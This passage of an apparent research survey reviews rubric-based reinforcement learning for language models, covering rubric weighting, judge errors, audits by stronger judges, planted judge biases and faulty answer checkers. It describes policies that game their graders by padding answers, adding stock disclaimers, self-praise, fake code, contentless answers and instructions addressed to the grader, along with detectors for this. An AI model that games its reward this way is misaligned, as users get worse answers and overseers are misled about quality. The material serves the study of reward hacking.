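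Zhang and colleagues chose rubrics for the last of these reasons, that a criterion can capture what is good about another model's response without its style. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, object that criteria drawn from particular responses can inherit those responses' biases. In the one direct training test here, Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists written from the instruction alone with checklists written after seeing responses of varying quality, and the second kind did better. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, the first kind raised the share of fully satisfied prompts from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent, and the second kind raised it to 75.3. But the responses came from small models in the policy's own family, so the test gives little evidence about whether checklists would pick up a stronger model's mannerisms.

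*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that favours rubrics, contrasts reward models, which learn a ranking, with rubric-based training, which is supposed to teach the reasons behind the ranking. It also cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria completely misses some possible true reward. The survey uses this proof against single scores, but a static rubric is also a finite, fixed set, so if anything the proof supports revising rubrics.

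### Rubrics against overall judge scores

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train the same policy against several rewards, all from GPT-4o-mini. For the simplest reward, the judge received the prompt and the response and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. For another, it also received a reference answer. Two rewards used the prompt's rubric. The "explicit" one was the usual weighted average of separate marks. For the "implicit" one, the judge received the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

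The implicit version did best. Compared with the plain overall score, it raised results in relative terms by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A generic rubric used for every prompt did worse than the prompt-specific ones. The study is good evidence for giving the judge specific criteria, but it does not support the argument for separate yes-or-no marks, because the best-performing reward was still an overall score, from a judge that had been given those criteria.

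The 31 per cent also overstates what the rubric format contributes. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric writer had seen a reference answer, which the plain judge had not. A smaller experiment separates the two effects. The policies trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, and their scores on 1,000 others were:

| | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 23.9% | 31.7% |
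| Implicit rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the model that wrote the rubric had the reference answer. The rubric added 8 points when neither side had a reference and 4 when both did. Rubrics written by people reached 34.8 per cent, about the same as the best synthetic ones.

HealthBench grades responses against criteria, much as the rubric reward does, so it may favour policies trained on rubrics. GPQA-Diamond does not have this problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

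Gunjal and colleagues also found evidence that criteria make judging easier. With a rubric, judges of every size were more likely to score a doctor-approved answer above a deliberately damaged copy, and small judges improved most. The same pattern appeared in training. Policies trained with judges of different sizes scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without them. The largest gain, 0.047, came with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

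### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues compared rubrics with both trained reward models and a plain judge. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had a 72-billion-parameter model write a checklist for each. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses per instruction. The same 72-billion-parameter model scored each response from 0 to 100 on each criterion 25 times, and the scores were averaged. They also included a program's result for any criterion that a program could check exactly. They used a weighted average to choose the better response, then trained the policy with DPO on the 40 per cent of pairs whose scores differed most on any single criterion.

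For the comparisons, they instead chose the better response with one of two reward models, Skywork or ArmoRM, or with the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

| Source of preferences | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
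| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three tests measure whether a response obeys explicit constraints, and the last two are win rates on general requests. Checklists were the only source of preferences that lowered none of the scores, although the gain on strict IFEval was negligible. They did best on the tests that most resemble checklists. Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and clearly better on AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better response overall. The paper's title is therefore too broad. In its data, checklists are better for following detailed instructions, but a good reward model can still be better for general appeal.

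The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they share a judge. The checklist added between 3.6 and 8 points on every test. The programs explain only part of this gain, since the FollowBench score without them was 73.8, well above the plain judge's 70.3. The main drawback is the computation required. Grading all the responses took about four days on eight high-end GPUs, although using five scores per criterion instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit.

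Training with checklists produced better policies on the constraint tests, even though the checklist judge was worse than Skywork at predicting preferences. On the harder chat questions of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Skywork picked the preferred response 89.9 per cent of the time and the checklist judge 80.7 per cent. On safety questions, the figures were 93.0 and 71.4 per cent. Liu and Wang also found that a rubric-based judge that predicted preferences more accurately did not always train a better policy.

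This weakens another kind of evidence for rubrics, the accuracy of judges that use them. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to use rubrics, and it averaged 70.1 per cent on a group of preference benchmarks, against 61.7 for the best 7-billion-parameter rival. This large gain in accuracy does not by itself show that training against the judge produces better models. The rubric format alone does not explain the gain either, because an untuned model of the same size that wrote a rubric before judging averaged only 57.7.

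Viswanathan and colleagues' design also limits what their study can show about over-optimisation, because they used DPO to train the policy on a fixed set of pairs. The policy's new responses were not scored during training. GRPO scores new responses in every round, which gives the policy many more chances to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Reward models and rubrics on the same medical prompts

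Zhang and colleagues ran the closest comparison between the two kinds of reward under GRPO, in an appendix to *Chasing the Tail*. They generated a pair of responses to each of 5,000 medical prompts, using either the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in each pair, and they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on its choices. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, which GPT-4.1-mini applied during training. For the final win rates, GPT-4.1 compared each trained policy with Qwen3-8B, a stronger relative of the starting model.

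| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Reward model, stronger model's responses | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Reward model, both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |
| Rubric as first written | 21.7% | 0.3004 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of strong responses | 26.5% | 0.3163 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs | 31.4% | 0.3348 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.3513 |

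Every reward improved on the untrained policy, which had a win rate of 10.8 per cent and a HealthBench score of 0.1721. But the initial rubric gave a win rate 5 points lower than the reward model trained on the policy's own responses, and about the same HealthBench score. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error from prompt sampling is about 2 points, so the gap in win rate is probably real, although another training run might give a different one. Rubrics did clearly better than the reward model only after several rounds of refinement, in which GPT-4.1 added criteria to tell strong responses apart.

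As Zhang and colleagues expected, the reward models had trouble with responses taken from other models. Training only on Gemini's responses produced a lower win rate and a lower HealthBench score than training on the policy's own. Using both sets raised the win rate by 4 points but left HealthBench unchanged. They interpret this as a sign that the reward model had picked up superficial features that GPT-4.1 rates highly. Training with the most refined rubric, which also drew on stronger models' responses, improved both scores.

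The comparison somewhat favours the rubric. A preference label records only which of two responses GPT-4.1 preferred, while a rubric can include the correct diagnosis. The model that applied the rubric was also more capable. And 5,000 pairs is a small dataset for training a reward model; Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reward models generalise better with more, and more varied, data. Their result therefore supports using refined rubrics where preference data are scarce, but it does not show that a rubric would beat a reward model trained on millions of pairs.

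### How the weights can decide the winner

A rubric needs weights as well as criteria, and the weights can matter more than the judge's marks. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. Response A meets two of the four criteria by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. Response B meets the other two by recommending one way and using no more than 12 words. If A's criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin. A rubric that lists these criteria without ranking them therefore doesn't determine which response is better.

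GRPO makes such a choice matter more. If A and B are the only two responses in the group, their advantages are +1 and −1 under the first weighting and −1 and +1 under the second, so training favours A in one case and B in the other. The advantages are just as large when the weights are close. With weights of 0.26 and 0.24, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.48, but dividing by the standard deviation still gives advantages of +1 and −1.

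Pan and colleagues say a rubric determines a winner only when every permitted weighting favours the same response. If the weights can be any positive numbers, the winner must be at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. They applied this test to 30,425 comparisons in which people had rated two responses on four broad criteria, and one response won in 78 per cent of them. In the rest, each response was better on at least one criterion, or the two tied on all four.

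When the judge is left to weigh the criteria, as in Gunjal and colleagues' implicit version, it still makes trade-offs, but they are hidden. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a strong reasoning model, 400 comparisons with conflicting criteria and no rule for resolving them. It picked a winner in 44 per cent, and in 30 per cent it did so without stating the trade-off it had made. When given an explicit rule to leave conflicts undecided, it always complied.

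*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes cases in which equal weights let several minor points of style outweigh factual correctness, or count one property more than once because several criteria describe it. But attempts to improve the weights have brought little measurable benefit. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's marks fixed, changed only how the marks were combined, and found no consistent improvement. In Gunjal and colleagues' ablation, policies scored 37.2 per cent with importance labels on the criteria and 38.8 per cent without them.

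These findings are compatible if most pairs of responses have the same winner under any sensible weighting, as in Pan and colleagues' human ratings. But training pushes the policy towards whatever earns points most easily, rather than sampling pairs at random. Under a weighted sum, the policy can make up for a missed diagnosis with several easy pieces of advice. Zhang and colleagues say they used a weighted average for simplicity and that it is not the best way to combine criteria.

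### What a final score leaves open

A policy can finish with a higher score because it learned more from its reward, even if it also exploited the reward more. In the earlier example of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, the gain in gold score is 0.75 both at d = 1, where the policy is still improving, and at d = 3, well past the peak. A table of final scores would rate the two policies as equal. To show that rubrics reduce over-optimisation, an experiment has to track the proxy reward and an independent measure of quality throughout training.

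The training rubric cannot provide that measure. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that the rubric score rises whether the policy has improved or has merely learned the judge's quirks. A benchmark with similar criteria may not be independent enough either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts with the usual weighted sum. The policy's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which most rubric papers report, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, agreed on by doctors, that test whether the response gets the main decision right. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

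The damage was not universal, since both judges strongly preferred the trained policy's creative writing and they disagreed about science. The experiments included no policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so they do not show whether one would have done less harm. But they cast doubt on using HealthBench gains, including those reported by Gunjal et al. and Zhang et al., as evidence that a rubric has prevented exploitation.

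## Audits by independent judges: what models learn to exploit in a fixed rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on static rubrics and had three stronger models regrade the same responses at regular points during training. They found that a weak judge passed many responses that did not meet the criteria. They also found that, even with a strong judge, training made medical answers worse in ways the criteria did not cover.

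### The design

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7 billion parameters), with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics written by language models. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge and one with a strong judge, with all other settings the same.

The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its grades never influenced training. The table compares the two training judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses. "Wrongly passed" is the share of all criteria that the judge marked as met but the panel did not.

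| Training judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly passed, medicine | Wrongly passed, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The panel is made of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared all five judges with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert marks per field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These scores confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge, but they do not show that the panel is better than GPT-OSS-120B, so the panel may be wrong when those two disagree. The expert marks also cover different rubrics and responses from those in the training experiments.

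### Judge failure and the exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the current policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and both the training judge and the panel graded its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the exploitation rate, the share of the policy's newest credit that the panel rejects.

For each criterion, let w be its weight. N is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel judges mark it as not met now, and 0 otherwise. Adding up over all criteria and prompts,

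exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and every panel judge rejects the criterion with weight 3 and one with weight 1. The exploitation rate is then 4/10, or 40 per cent. A criterion does not count as exploited if even one panel judge accepts it, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

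With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

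Random marking errors can produce a high exploitation rate without any exploitation, which makes the rate hard to interpret. For example, a policy that has stopped changing might meet 500 criteria and miss 1,500. If the judge gets a random tenth of each group wrong at each check, 45 met criteria and 135 unmet ones will newly gain credit between two checks, an exploitation rate of 75 per cent. Part of the rise under the weak judge may therefore come from real improvements becoming rarer, which leaves random errors as a larger share of the new credit.

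The rewards are better evidence. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. This is over-optimisation as Gao and colleagues described it, though the decline is small. In science, the panel's reward levelled off.

HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues tested both medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. By these scores it lost about a fifth of its gain, though Mahmoud and colleagues report a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. Each setting had only one training run, so chance could explain the weak-judge policy's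 small decline. However, the large gap between the two judges' exploitation rates appeared in both fields.

Other researchers have adopted similar audits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge from another model family rejects.

### How judges go wrong

From the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three types. The examples in the table are invented.

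| Failure | Share | Criterion | Response that the judge wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells the reader to stop taking ibuprofen and see a doctor | "See a doctor about the stomach pain." |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that antibiotics do not work against colds | "Colds come from viruses, so rest and drink plenty." |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Gives 4 grams a day as the maximum adult dose of paracetamol | "Be careful not to take too much paracetamol." |

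Judges accepted partial answers even though their instructions said to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that a judge may also keep giving credit for text after researchers delete it.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types hardly varied between judges, between fields or during training. The policies apparently produced more and more of the partial and vague answers that judges already tended to pass, rather than discovering a single special trick. However, a language model sorted these mistakes, so some of this similarity may come from how it classifies explanations.

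### A stopping signal that needs no outside judge

Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign in the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric in the current policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each test prompt. Then they calculate how probable the same policy finds each response with the rubric in its instructions, and how probable it finds it with only the prompt:

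gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. Suppose the log-probability per token is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.3 without it. The gap is then −0.5, so seeing the rubric makes each token about 1.65 times as likely on average. If training raises the log-probability without the rubric to −1.0, the gap shrinks to −0.2 and the factor to 1.22.

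In each of the four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's own reward did not indicate when the panel's reward had peaked, since it peaked at or near the end of training. Across the three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was closest to zero would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13 per cent below its peak. Following the training judge to the end left it between 0.45 and 1.81 per cent below, so the benefit of stopping at the right time was small in these runs.

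The signal would be meaningless if the responses written with the rubric got worse during training, because the gap could then close for the wrong reason. Mahmoud and colleagues found no such decline in the weak-judge runs, where it was most likely. In medicine, the panel gave these responses rewards between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric, about twice the trained policy's best score without it.

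The self-internalisation gap cannot detect a rubric gap, because it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept improving until near the end and so gave no reason to stop early. But judges without the rubric rated that run's final policy below the starting model.

### Rubric gaps: better scores and worse answers

For this comparison, the three panel models judged the final policy against the starting model on 500 medical prompts. When they had the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent. They also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

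| Quality, judged without the rubric | Starting model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

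All three judges agreed on the direction of change in completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench prompts. Among those where both comparisons produced a winner, the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model 57 per cent of the time. The trained policy's answers also grew less there, from an average of about 2,070 characters to 3,440, compared with 2,090 to 5,780 on the main medical prompts.

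A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons with its starting model when they were judged without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves encourage this. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical prompts and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6 per cent rewarded avoiding something, such as a false statement. The rest fitted neither group. A rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

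Training pushed the policy in the direction the weights favoured. The share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. The policy could add these easily, because much the same sentence fits almost any medical question.

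For a given prompt, versions of the policy that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to write longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) and make more false claims (0.20). Meeting avoidance criteria was unrelated to length. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim that the imbalance caused the decline.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation directly. They trained the same starting model on RubricHub with a different judge, then compared the trained model with the starting model, using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions for judging without a rubric. In medicine, the model trained with the ordinary rubric reward won 3.1 per cent of comparisons, and its answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. With more weight on the avoidance criteria, the win rate was 8.5 per cent. With two general criteria added to every rubric, one against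 unnecessary material and one against factual errors, it was 4.3 per cent. With a reward that also depended on the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, it was 68.0 per cent.

So the balance of weights cannot be the whole explanation. A likely reason the two general criteria have little effect is that each is a single yes-or-no mark. Once an answer has failed the criterion against unnecessary material, further padding does not lower its score. And if all 16 responses in a GRPO group fail it, the criterion provides no training signal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests instead that the harm comes from adding up separate marks.

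### Do judges without a rubric just prefer short answers?

A defender of the trained policy could argue that its answers are fuller and that judges without a rubric mark them down for length. Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions give this argument some support. They told judges to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to place a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness score also depends on the number of errors, not their rate. One or two wrong claims get a 5, and three or four get a 3. An answer with 1 error in 10 claims therefore scores higher on correctness than an answer with 3 errors in 30, although both have the same error rate. This matters for the medical run, where meeting more inclusion criteria was associated with more false claims but not with a higher share of false claims.

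Changing the judge's instructions can also reverse the result. One of Ryu and colleagues' experimental policies, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, won 21 per cent of comparisons with the starting model under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, but 89 per cent under instructions taken from Rezaei and colleagues. Ryu and colleagues did not report results under the second set for the policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward, so its heavy defeat may also depend partly on the instructions.

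Judges may also overlook what a short answer leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Judges set up in eight different ways scored the flawed copy below the original 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when one was missing, where 50 per cent is chance. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one, much as a judge checks an answer against a rubric. A judge is therefore better placed to notice omissions when it has a rubric, and may score short answers too highly without one.

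But the panel rated the trained policy more than a point higher for completeness, so it did detect some of the starting model's omissions. Language models can also distinguish padding from useful content. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Claude scored answers slightly lower when they were lengthened without new content, but it identified the more complete answer 96 per cent of the time when the extra length was useful.

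People who compare answers without a rubric do not generally favour the shorter one either. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers evaluated legal work that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Their direct comparisons recovered the intended order far better than their rubric scores did, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15 respectively. About two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length, with longer documents favoured. Some of this preference may be legitimate, because thorough legal work tends to be longer.

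The best evidence against the reply comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where the policy's score on the doctors' criteria fell in all three training runs. Halving the maximum response length during training made the policy's answers 42 per cent shorter, but that score recovered only about one of the 28 points it had lost. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test does not rule out length entirely. Part of the problem seems to be what the extra text does to the answer. In one emergency, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

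Some of the padding would put off any reader. Ryu and colleagues give an example from a reply to a question about allergies and coughing. The policy answers, signs off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then starts again with much the same material, doing this several times.

How far the trained policy's extra coverage makes up for its length depends on how heavily length is penalised. *MDIA* (2026) describes an official correction in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, which deducts 0.0000294 for every character beyond 2,000. At the average answer lengths in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge medical run, this correction would reduce the HealthBench gain from 0.096 to about 0.056. More than half the gain remains after this modest penalty, so the trained policy does cover more of what doctors asked for. The 78.4 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how much worse its answers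 are. But the extra true claims in an answer do not help a patient who reads three false claims instead of one.

### What each failure calls for

A better judge reduces judge failures. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the number of wrongly credited criteria to about a seventh and more than halved the loss of overall quality. Clearer criteria may also help. The most common mistake was crediting a compound criterion when the response met only part of it, which a rubric can avoid by listing "stop taking ibuprofen" and "see a doctor" as separate criteria.

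Fixing a gap in a rubric requires better criteria, but Ryu and colleagues' two general criteria show that naming a fault may not be enough. A new criterion also has to score the policy's current responses differently from one another, or it will not affect training.

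## Experiments with known flaws in the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues had to compare a weak judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models to tell that it was passing bad responses, and the stronger models make mistakes too. In ordinary training on open-ended tasks, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers can only infer exploitation. A real judge also has many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace an unwanted behaviour in the policy to one of them or to say when the behaviour began. Some researchers avoid these problems by planting a flaw in the judge, or by measuring its flaws before training, and then watching what the policy does.

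### A rubric judge with one planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL. They start from the idea that

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

In real training, only the left-hand side is visible. CHERRL uses a reward whose parts researchers can track separately:

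proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

An ordinary rubric judge gives the clean score, which is between 0 and 1. A second judge checks for one planted feature, and b is 1 if the response has it and 0 if not. The bonus is large enough that a response with a clean score of 0.4 and the feature beats one with a clean score of 0.8 and no feature.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts. In each run, they planted one of four biases in the judge. They defined the start of hacking as the step at which the average bonus reached about 0.1 and the feature favoured by the bias appeared in roughly a fifth of the top-scoring responses. Because these thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common starting step.

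| Bias | What earns the bonus | Onset, VerInstruct | Onset, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Tone | Warm closing phrases | None | Step 68 |
| Format | A fixed structure | Step 301 | None |
| Self-praise | Praise of the response itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feature was too rare in the other two for the policy to discover it in time.

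To explain the differences in onset, they compared the odds of each feature appearing in responses with good and poor clean scores over the first 60 steps. The policy quickly exploited features that were about equally common in both. Self-praise, which had about half the odds of appearing in good responses as in poor ones, took far longer. This makes sense because training on the clean part of the reward initially works against a feature that is more common in poor responses.

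The evidence for this pattern is thin, though, with only one run per setting. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs, format bias on VerInstruct and lexical bias on HealthBench, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. They report that the pattern held. But at both bonus sizes, the policy took more than 180 steps longer to exploit format bias than lexical bias, even though format bias had the higher odds ratio.

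A bias that the policy discovered late could still do serious damage. Training on the clean score alone raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a tone bias in the judge it reached 43.2, and with a lexical bias 44.4, but with a self-praise bias it fell to 36.1. Self-praise also did the most damage on IFBench, a test of instruction following, so a developer who checked only the first 400 steps would have missed the worst bias in both fields. A general benchmark might not have revealed the problem either. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the cleanly trained one, perhaps because the benchmark's own judge also rewards self-praise.

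The clean score is still a language model's judgement. Two of the paper's authors graded responses from 24 training steps themselves, and their grades differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average, which is small but not negligible compared with a bonus of 0.5.

### Finding the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues could use CHERRL to test detectors because it provides a reference time for each onset. Their detector is a language-model agent that reads the training logs, including the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but cannot see the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late responses, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at various steps and narrows down when its use began to rise sharply.

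The better of two versions detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the behaviour spread so gradually that the onset is uncertain by 142 steps. General coding agents given the same logs also detected the hacking every time, but their average errors ranged from 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which examined a few checkpoints one at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

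The agent costs about five US cents per run, far less than regrading every checkpoint with leading models. But it works on the logs of a finished run, so these results do not show that it could warn a developer in time. The test also covered only runs in which hacking had occurred, so it did not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

### Planted errors in a perfect checker

In arithmetic, a program can check every answer, so the true reward is known exactly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect checker for sums.

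Moderate random errors only slowed training. Suppose a checker passes a random 20 per cent of wrong answers and fails a random 10 per cent of right ones. Right answers then earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The policy still learns to prefer right answers, but the gap in reward is 70 per cent of what a perfect checker would give.

Errors that the policy could learn to trigger were much worse. In some runs, the checker passed any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was one that often opens a worked solution, the policy mostly kept its sound reasoning and added the word. When the word was associated with programming, the policy began to write imitation code and make up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports accuracies of 64.3 per cent in the first case and 0.6 per cent in the second, compared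 with 85.6 per cent with the perfect checker.

Egashira and colleagues then tried many short phrases as triggers. Among phrases that went with wrong answers, common ones tended to make training collapse, while rare ones usually died out before the policy could exploit them. Phrases that went with right answers tended to make accuracy level off early.

A checker that made fewer errors could do more harm. When the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start of training, but the policy ended up worse, probably because it learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

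### Predicting which flaw the policy will find

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small language model to compare mathematical answers with a reference answer. Fine-tuning made this judge more accurate, but about 450 steps into training a policy against it, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same responses did not. The policy had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content. The judge's base model also accepted many such answers in tests, but a policy trained against it never exploited this flaw. Knowing a judge's flaws is therefore not enough to predict whether a policy will exploit them.

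Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that it also matters how often the policy stumbles on each flaw. They define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = (rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern) × (rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it)

The expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per training step is the rate at which the policy produces a pattern, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it and by the 256 responses in each step. In one run, the policy produced one pattern in 2.13 per cent of responses and the judge accepted it 61 per cent of the time, which gives 3.3 wrongly rewarded responses per step. The judge accepted another pattern 90 per cent of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59 per cent of responses, which gives 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern, although the judge accepted the second at a higher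 rate.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of answer without real working, such as meaningless text, bare claims to be correct and instructions addressed to the grader. Their policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote these by itself, with only 19 of 174,760 responses fitting any pattern. They therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples in which each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent, and rotated these shares over three versions of the policy so that every pattern was tested at every share. Changing a pattern's share affects how often the policy produces it but not how the judge treats it, so the two factors can be separated.

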